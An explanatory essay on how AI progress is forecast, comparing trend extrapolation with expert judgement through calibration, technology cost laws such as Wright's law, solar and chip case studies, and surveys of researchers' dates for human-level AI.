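# Predicting AI progress: trend data and the hopes, fears and biases of forecasters

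## The two claims and how a forecast is checked

Forecasting AI progress means stating what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and with what effects. A forecast is a claim about the future that is definite enough to check later, and it often comes with a probability or a range. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around such forecasts. Forecasters make them by surveying researchers, running prediction markets, projecting the growth of computing power and charting scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems. Their dates for human-level AI differ by decades. People also disagree about whether these forecasts are evidence of how the technology will develop or of the forecasters' hopes, fears and interests.

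One camp holds that AI progress follows regularities that anyone can measure and extend. Joel Becker works at METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can finish on their own. In *Straight lines on graphs*, written as joelbkr, he says that people rarely come to this view through argument. They make private guesses about what comes next, notice that a straight line through past results did better, and eventually accept the view. (The line is usually straight on a scale where each step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor.) The claim's strength is that it is comparative. Lines may break and nobody may know why they hold, but extending them would still have worked better than trusting a sense of what was plausible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* suggests that guesses fall short because of "exponential blindness", a tendency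 to underestimate exponential growth.

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the obvious objection to extending trends. Anyone who extended a few years of Tesla's rapid growth far enough would conclude that the company will take over the world economy. We reject that conclusion because we understand what would stop the growth, which a chart doesn't show. This is a strong objection to extending a line without limit, but a weaker one over a year or two, when the trend-follower only needs the line to land closer to the outcome than the guess does.

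The other camp holds that forecasts about AI mostly reflect the forecaster's own hopes, fears and biases. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue a version of this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can argue from past cases, as an insurer does from the accidents of similar drivers, or from a reliable model. Astronomers partly do the latter for asteroids, using thousands of small impacts to infer how often large ones occur. For human extinction through AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find no similar cases and no such model. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also give reasons why these feelings would lean towards high estimates. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become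 AI researchers, and colleagues then reinforce the belief. In parts of the AI safety community, a high stated probability of doom seems to have become a sign of commitment.

Narayanan and Kapoor confine these points about bias to existential risk. They note that if election forecasters favoured incumbents, a few elections would reveal the bias. Their argument is therefore weaker wherever outcomes are frequent enough to check forecasts against. In 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a broader complaint in MIT Technology Review. His article, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, gave seven common reasons for mistaken predictions about AI, though people can make mistakes in reasoning without being influenced by hope or fear.

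Both claims can be partly true of the same forecast, because someone has to choose what to measure, which curve to fit and how far to extend it. Becker acknowledges this. He suspects that the tasks most informative for METR's measurements have come to resemble the tasks on which developers train their systems, partly because measurement and training both need tasks that are easy to check automatically. If so, the measured trend rises faster than AI ability in general. He also counts only about 20 effective data points, too few to tell a real change of pace from luck, and calls his confidence in straight lines an intuition. Arguing from past cases leaves just as much room for choice. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on a Greek exit from the euro, which an analyst could class as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency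 conversion, each of which may give different odds.

### Three kinds of forecast

How much a forecast relies on judgement depends on what it predicts. Short-lead forecasts rely on it least. They predict the value of a measured quantity a year or two ahead, such as a benchmark score or METR's time horizon (the length, in skilled-human working time, of tasks that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%). Even some critics of extrapolation accept it over this period. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to a book about the danger of such AI, answers no, but accepts that a trend that has held steady for many years often continues for another year or two.

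A long-lead forecast carries the same quantity many years ahead, and here small disagreements about pace become enormous. The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is the time it takes to double, and the growth over any period follows from it:

growth factor = 2^(elapsed time ÷ doubling time)

To go the other way, divide the elapsed time by the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the growth of the computing power used for leading AI models as 4.2-fold a year since 2010, which works out at a doubling time of 5.8 months. Becker takes 3 to 7 months as the usual range for trends in AI capabilities. The two ends of that range give these growth factors:

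| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 10.8 | 380 |

The two answers differ by a factor of about 5 after one year and more than 2,700 after five years, assuming growth stays exponential throughout. As CeSIA notes, physical or economic limits must end exponential growth at some point, but it is hard to know when.

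The third kind concerns an event with no agreed measure, such as "human-level AI" or a catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, lists eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). One requires AI to do most economically valuable work at human level, another requires it to automate nearly all AI research, and another requires an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The review also distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

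A measured trend helps little in predicting such events unless someone knows which value of the trend corresponds to the event. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text. Researchers can project perplexity quite well, but nobody could have told from the projection how good a model would be at chess. *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes a related limit. Extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems already do with some minimal competence, but a poor one for tasks they cannot yet do. The author expects most future economic gains to come from tasks AI systems cannot yet do, so on this view a forecaster who only extends trends will underestimate those gains.

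### Bias, scatter and ignorance

A forecast can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's wishes. Bias is error that leans in one direction. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate it with a team at a shooting arcade whose shots land systematically off target, so that an observer would bet on the next shot landing in the same area. Scatter, or noise, is error that varies from one judgement to the next with no common direction. Ignorance is a lack of relevant information. An ignorant forecaster may be neither biased nor noisy, but their estimates do not rise and fall with the truth. In the notation of *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023), where θ is the estimate and T the true value, bias is the average of θ − T and information is the covariance of θ and T.

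In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues built a statistical model to separate the effects of these three on forecast accuracy. They applied it to forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. More than 20,000 people made over a million forecasts on some 500 questions, according to Satopää's 2023 lecture slides, also titled *Bias, Information, Noise*. Training, teamwork and talent tracking all made forecasters more accurate, and a surprisingly large part of the improvement came from less noise. The same team found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021) that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging a survey of experts therefore does little to correct a bias they share, such as a tendency to predict early dates.

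When two people give conflicting answers, the disagreement proves that somebody is wrong, but it doesn't show why. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Daniel Kahneman gives the example of two doctors who make different diagnoses, at least one of whom must be mistaken. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) applies the same reasoning to predicted dates for human-level AI, which differed by a century or so. Many of the dates had to be wrong, but the distribution as a whole could still be informative.

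Disagreement about probabilities is weaker evidence of a mistake, since two careful people with different evidence can reasonably give different odds. That explanation is less convincing once they have shared their evidence. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions) spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the experts' median probability of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3%, the superforecasters' was 0.38%, and few people changed their minds. The gap could come from fear in one group, complacency in the other, or knowledge that one group failed to convey, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. Agreement wouldn't have been reassuring either, because people who share a bias can agree closely, as the biased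 team in the shooting arcade does.

### Calibration, scores and baselines

Comparing many forecasts with their outcomes helps to separate these errors. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, one who gave it 50% scores 0.25, and one who gave it 90% scores 0.01.

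A single bad score proves little, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Over many questions, however, forecasters can expect the lowest, and so best, average score if they state the probabilities they actually believe. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% scores 0.09 on average, one who says 0% scores 0.10, and one who says 50% scores 0.25.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If 50 of 100 possible events happen, a forecaster who gives each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster gives 80% to half the events, of which 40 happen, and 20% to the rest, of which 10 happen. She is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16, because she knows something about which events are more likely. The average score also does not show whether an improvement came from better information or less bias.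 *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares language models trained to forecast under different scoring rules. The version trained on the Brier score gained the most from information, while a version trained on a different rule gained the most from reduced bias.

Scores also need a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster ought to beat. The no-change forecast predicts that a quantity will stay where it is. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. Suppose a quantity was 100 last year and is 200 now. For next year, the no-change forecast is 200, a trend of yearly doubling gives 400, and an expert predicts 300. If the outcome is 380, the trend misses by 20 and the expert by 80. If it is 230, the no-change forecast misses by 30 and the expert by 70. The expert does worse than one of the simple rules both times, though nobody could have known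 beforehand which one.

Forecasters draw a related distinction between the outside view, a prediction based on how similar cases turned out, and the inside view, a prediction based on the details of the case at hand. To predict how long a kitchen renovation will take, you could look at how long other people's kitchens took (the outside view) or add up the times in the builder's schedule (the inside view). People disagree about which view deserves more weight for AI.

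Scores are almost useless for checking forecasts of rare catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better record under the Brier score, and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The trillion is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, a rough calculation puts the number nearer a hundred thousand, which is still about two hundred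 times the number of questions in the intelligence tournaments.

Some of the dates people once gave for human-level AI have passed, and those predictions failed. But as Sarma and colleagues point out, human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet judge forecasters by how accurately they predicted it, and good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to it.

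## Trends against expert judgement in other technologies

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician who reads a patient's file can predict the patient's outcome better than a formula applied to the same file. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, distinguishes the clinical method, in which a person weighs the information informally, sometimes after discussing it with colleagues, from the mechanical method, in which an equation or other fixed procedure produces the prediction. Across 136 studies of many kinds of outcome, the mechanical method almost always did as well or better.

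Formulas usually had only a modest advantage over expert judgement. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, with the two roughly tied in the rest.

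These studies favoured the formulas, because researchers could fit them to many earlier patients with known outcomes. Even Meehl accepted that a clinician who knows a decisive fact missing from the formula, such as a patient's broken leg, should overrule it. A technology, though, has only one history, and an engineer may know a lot about it that isn't in the price record. Meehl's result makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that trends would beat technology experts too.

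### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally for the claim that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative for an improving technology. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by roughly 10% a year. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, tied cost to experience instead of time:

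cost = a × (total units produced so far)^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage, which is about 20% if w is 0.32. The two laws have different implications for policy because Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall only as long as people keep producing, whereas Moore's law predicts that it will fall whatever anybody does.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws by hindcasting. They fitted each law to the data available at a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened afterwards. Their data covered 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers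 dropped it from the comparison. Its extra variable had allowed it to fit random variation in the past data along with the trend.

The two laws performed so similarly because production usually grew exponentially too. Suppose a technology's cost falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year while its cumulative production grows at 30%. Cost then follows Wright's law with w = 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.33, so a chart of past costs can't distinguish between the two laws. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that in the vast majority of cases the two laws' forecasts erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Their agreement therefore adds little confidence, much as agreement among experts adds little if they share a bias.

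### How quickly a trend forecast loses accuracy

A trend forecast is much more useful if we know how wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the log cost moves by a constant amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

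The shocks accumulate, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. To forecast, take the latest log cost and add the average past yearly change for each year ahead. If K is the standard deviation of the shocks, m the number of past yearly changes used and τ the lead time in years, the expected squared error of the forecast is:

expected squared error ÷ K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

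The first term, τ, comes from the shocks that will accumulate before the target date. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift. That error repeats every year, so it grows in proportion to the lead time, and its square grows with τ². A longer record reduces the second term but not the first. Once the lead time exceeds the length of the record, uncertainty about the drift contributes more than future shocks do. The fraction in front corrects for estimating K from the same data and matters only for short records.

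For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated K at 0.15. Putting that into the formula gives the following typical errors, where a factor of 2 means that the actual cost is double or half the forecast:

| Lead time | 5 yearly changes | 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 17 years | 6.3 | 2.2 |

The solar record covered 33 yearly changes, with an average drift in log price of −0.10 a year. From a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013, the forecast change in log price by 2030 is 17 × −0.10 = −1.7, or a price of about $0.15. The simple formula gives a standard deviation of 0.79 on the log scale, which puts the 2013 price more than two standard deviations above the forecast and the chance of a higher price in 2030 at under 2%. But real shocks tend to come in runs, and Farmer and Lafond's correction for this raises the standard deviation to about 1.03 and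 the chance to about 5%. Two corrected standard deviations either side of the forecast give a range from $0.02 to $1.18, which is very wide for a technology with such a steady history.

They tested the method with more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, using only six years of data for each forecast. The errors grew with lead time about as the corrected formula predicts. They had chosen the size of the correction to match these errors, but a single value fitted all 20 lead times. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than predicted.

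I would be more impressed by this if the selection had been blind.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) note in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. The hindcasts are good evidence that improving technologies tend to improve steadily, but weaker evidence that a technology improving today will keep doing so.

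### Experts against trends in energy

Jing Meng and colleagues made the most direct comparison of trends with technology experts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They compared the probability ranges experts had given in surveys for future energy costs with ranges from four statistical models based on Wright's or Moore's law. The models used only data from before each forecast. They then checked both sets of forecasts against the costs of six energy technologies in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts were made.

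The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. But both methods underestimated progress, with middle estimates above the actual cost for five of the six, probably because government policies and market changes sped up the whole sector. Six related technologies over one decade are a small sample, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models generally beat experts.

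The experts' narrow ranges may be a more general problem than the direction of their errors. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that past reviews often found experts seriously overconfident, with outcomes falling outside their ranges too often. The direction of error varies, and some forecasters have been far too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

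Experts may also hold back forecasts that sound extreme. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast. If he is right, a survey will understate what some experts privately expect.

Expert judgement may be more useful when experts are asked about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much customisation it needed, then used past data on similar technologies to turn the answers into rates of cost decline. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs.

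### Plateaus that came late, and plateaus that came

Large energy models show how expert judgement can make a trend forecast worse. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Over the decade, these rates compound to falls of 23% and 80%. Many such models include Wright's law, but their builders add minimum costs and limits on how fast solar can spread. Way and colleagues found no empirical support for the minimum costs, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them. A simple Wright's law forecast made in 2010 came much closer to the 2020 cost. The modellers called their outputs projections, not forecasts, but policymakers relied on them anyway.

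*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar error in projections of solar power installation. In a series of editions, the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* projected that solar growth would level off at about the time of publication, and each time the growth continued. The post also describes United Nations projections for countries where birth rates were falling steadily. The UN repeatedly predicted that the decline was about to slow, but it did not.

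The forecasters had a sound reason to expect a plateau, since birth rates can't fall below zero and solar panels can't cover more than the Earth, but they were wrong about when it would come. The post uses these cases because the plateau didn't arrive when predicted, so they can't show how often such predictions fail.

Some trends do level off. Airspeed records rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to jets, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h in 1976. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a good engineer could have worked out the limit of the last engine type, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for a successor. That is plausible, but it is easier to say in hindsight, and the engineer's calculation alone would not have been enough, because earlier engines also had limits and new designs replaced them.

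Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs each second, is a better-documented case. It rose from a few million cycles a second around 1980 to more than three billion in the early 2000s, and has risen only slowly since. For decades, engineers could lower a transistor's voltage as they shrank it, so a chip of a given size used about the same power even at a higher speed. Around 2005 they could no longer do this, because at lower voltages too much current leaked through transistors that were switched off, so faster chips would have overheated. Engineers had anticipated the problem. In 2001 Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that, if trends continued, chips would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor.

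By 2003, clock speed and transistors per chip had looked like a single trend for 30 years. Extrapolating clock speed from that point would have given badly wrong forecasts within a few years, while forecasts of transistors per chip would have stayed roughly right for another decade. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Predicting which trend would end first required knowledge of the physics.

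### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper offered a reason to doubt long-range forecasts of this kind on principle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can scientifically predict how knowledge will grow. To predict a discovery in detail, you would have to know it already, and then it would no longer be a future discovery.

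The usual reply to Popper's argument that future discoveries can't be predicted is that a total can be regular even when its parts are unpredictable. Way and colleagues make this point about solar power, wind power and batteries, whose costs are predictable even though the innovations that lower them are not. In 1990, a forecaster could have predicted that solar panels would get cheaper by about 10% a year without knowing which manufacturing improvements would come next. Popper's argument allows for this, since he accepted that economists could predict what would happen under given conditions. The record of attempts to predict specific discoveries fits his argument better. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT Technology Review forecast poorly when it picked breakthrough technologies, and suggests watching measured rates of improvement instead.

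The reply to Popper's objection works only where there are many small discoveries, none of which matters much on its own. If a technology needs one particular idea that nobody has had yet, there aren't many discoveries to add up to a regular trend, and the objection still holds.

### How much of this applies to AI

The evidence applies most directly to the cost of computing, which Nagy and colleagues and Farmer and Lafond included in their data. It applies less well to what AI systems can do, because benchmarks don't provide a constant unit over decades as watts do for solar capacity. Benchmark scores have a maximum, and developers replace a benchmark once systems approach it. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge a milder version of this problem in their data, where a modern television counts as the same product as a much worse one from decades earlier.

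AI records are also short, and fast progress tends to be erratic. Across their 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that K rose with the rate of improvement, at roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. If a hypothetical AI cost had halved every year for seven years and behaved like the technologies in their data, K would be about 0.55, and the formula would give a typical error of a factor of 4 at three years and 27 at ten. The trend would still be informative, since the forecast improvement is 8-fold at three years and about 1,000-fold at ten, but a chart with only a single trend line would make the forecast look much more precise than it is.

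The difference between Moore's law and Wright's law also matters for AI. AI developers have increased their spending on computing power very quickly, so it is hard to separate the effects of time and spending on a chart of capability against time. If progress depends on spending, the trend will slow when spending does, even if each dollar still buys as much progress as before.

Solar forecasters were too cautious, but nuclear forecasters were far too optimistic, so the solar record doesn't show that AI experts must be too cautious. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a simple trend is hard to beat over a few years when the quantity is well measured. Simple baselines also beat individual forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. None of the studies of technology costs tested predictions of an event with no agreed measure, such as the arrival of human-level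 AI. Forecasts of when such events will happen have relied mainly on asking experts.

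## Experts' dates for human-level AI

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when artificial general intelligence would arrive. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% answered that it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. All of them used the same definition, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. The poll was too small to tell us much about researchers in general, but it shows that experts disagree even about whether AGI already exists, which makes their dates still harder to score.

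We can still check whether experts give the same date when the wording changes, whether specialists give different dates from other people, and how the dates change over time. Dates that shift with trivial changes of wording are probably unreliable, though consistent dates could also be wrong.

### Early predictions

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in a document that gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten scientists could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. These problems occupied researchers for decades. Few people knew more about the subject, but they had almost no past attempts to learn from.

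The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, judged its prospects better. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) he argued that researchers were mistaking early successes on easy problems for steps towards solving hard ones, and that people understand situations in ways that explicit rules can't capture. The slow progress of rule-based AI over the next two decades supported his view. He was less reliable on particulars. In 1967 he lost to a chess program after disparaging how such programs played. His argument was also little help in predicting when a method that didn't depend on explicit rules might work.

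The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his forecasts on the growth of computing power. He has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. It is too early to say whether he is right. Of the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009, he later judged 86% to be right, while outside volunteers put the figure at about half.

All of these people volunteered their views, but in the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists on how long computers would take to reach adult human intelligence. The middle answer was 50 years, and many respondents chose "more than 50". The middle answer was probably too early, since few people would have said in 2022 that computers had reached that level. Still, the poll doesn't fit the stereotype that AI researchers always expected success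 within 20 years. People with early dates may be more likely to publish them. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, guessed in 2015 that this bias makes public statements earlier than survey answers by less than a decade.

### A database of predictions and an error in its analysis

The best-known test of the stereotype is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year given a 50% chance if there was one.

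Predictions were often 50 years apart, but many clustered at 16 to 25 years after they were made. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. The paper concluded that expertise showed no sign of improving predictions of when AI would arrive.

A cynical explanation for the cluster is that 20 years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check during their career. An honest forecaster could produce the same pattern, however. Suppose that human-level AI requires an insight which has the same chance, p, of arriving in any year until it does. The median wait is then:

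median wait = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If the insight has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is 20 years, and it stays 20 years for as long as the insight hasn't arrived. Someone who said "20 years" in 1970 and again in 1990 would have been consistent, though they might have had no good reason to choose 3.4%. In its 2015 review, AI Impacts found only weak evidence that predictions cluster around 20 years, and little evidence that bias caused the clustering.

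The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence against the experts than it seems. A prediction could only have failed by 2012 if it named an earlier year, so one made in 1995 for 2050 couldn't be in the failed group, however bad it was. The group therefore leans towards short lead times, and 15 predictions are a small sample to draw a pattern from.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict a technology will arrive just before their own death, in time to save them. For 55 of the predictions, they compared the predicted date of AI with an estimate of when the predictor would die. Only 12 dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 30 years before and after it, about 17% would have fallen that close. This is little evidence that experts choose dates in the hope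 of living to see AI, although hope could still affect their dates in other ways.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It did have a column for how each predictor had arrived at the date, and 62 predictions were marked "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts. That label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts said. Experts who used a model or an argument were counted as non-experts. Rodney Brooks, Kurzweil and at least three other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

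Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them, with these results:

| Predictor | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups no longer look alike, because AGI researchers gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers did. The AGI researchers may have known more, or people who expected AGI soon may have been more likely to work on it, but we can't tell which from the recount.

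Armstrong and Sotala also had theoretical reasons to doubt experts' dates, which don't depend on the spreadsheet. Research on expertise finds that experts do best on repeated tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict the date of human-level AI typically do so once or a few times and get no feedback. Like Popper, Armstrong and Sotala doubted that anyone can predict when a discovery will come. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were confident that current methods are enough. If the majority is right, that doubt applies to any date for AGI.

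### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers who run surveys can avoid some of the selection in published predictions by choosing whom to ask. In a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by some time between 2040 and 2050. The largest series of surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times. AI Impacts asks people who have published at leading AI venues when "high-level machine intelligence" will be possible. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

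In the first round, in 2016, 352 researchers gave a median date of 2061 for this. The later rounds produced these medians, where the last column comes from a separate question about when machines could fully automate every occupation:

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

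AI Impacts collected answers for the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The expected wait for machines to do all tasks fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the findings.

Most of that fall happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date moved 13 years earlier. The obvious explanation is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys. But AI Impacts also began inviting people from six venues instead of two, so some of the change could have come from asking different people. Because the questions hardly changed, the direction of the shift is more believable than any single date.

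#### Tasks and occupations

The gap between the last two columns is harder to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but in the 2024 survey it was 56 years later.

AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no respondent had to contradict themselves to produce this result. But it assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. The researchers said they didn't know why the gap was so large, though differences in definition and presentation could explain part of it. One difference is that people asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon or AI researcher, and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the jobs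 that are hardest to automate may have made full automation seem further away. If so, people asked about tasks may not have thought hard enough about difficult ones, in which case 2042 is too early. Alternatively, concrete examples may make people underestimate general progress.

Experts' dates also depend on the form of the question. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years by which an event will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, and others for the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents usually give later dates in the second form. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the team found this effect in early rounds and has kept both forms since. Readers can therefore see the effect, but they can't tell from it which form better captures what respondents really believe.

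To get a single median, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves, and publishes the year in which the average reaches 50%. People who answer in the second form give no probability for anything more than 50 years away, so a date such as 2098 depends partly on the shape of the curves fitted to their answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of a median. Its suggested summary, which combines the questions about tasks and occupations, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This reflects what the researchers said much more closely than a single date such as 2047.

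Wording can affect estimates of small probabilities far more than it affects dates. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples such as the risk of a lightning strike, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. This is another reason to distrust a result that rests on one way of asking.

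#### Who answers

In 2024 AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to take its survey and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. These figures include people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate can bias the results if people with unusual views are more likely to reply. To limit this bias, AI Impacts pays respondents and keeps the invitation vague about the subject. It also compared the people who replied in 2023 with those who didn't. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply and tended to expect high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

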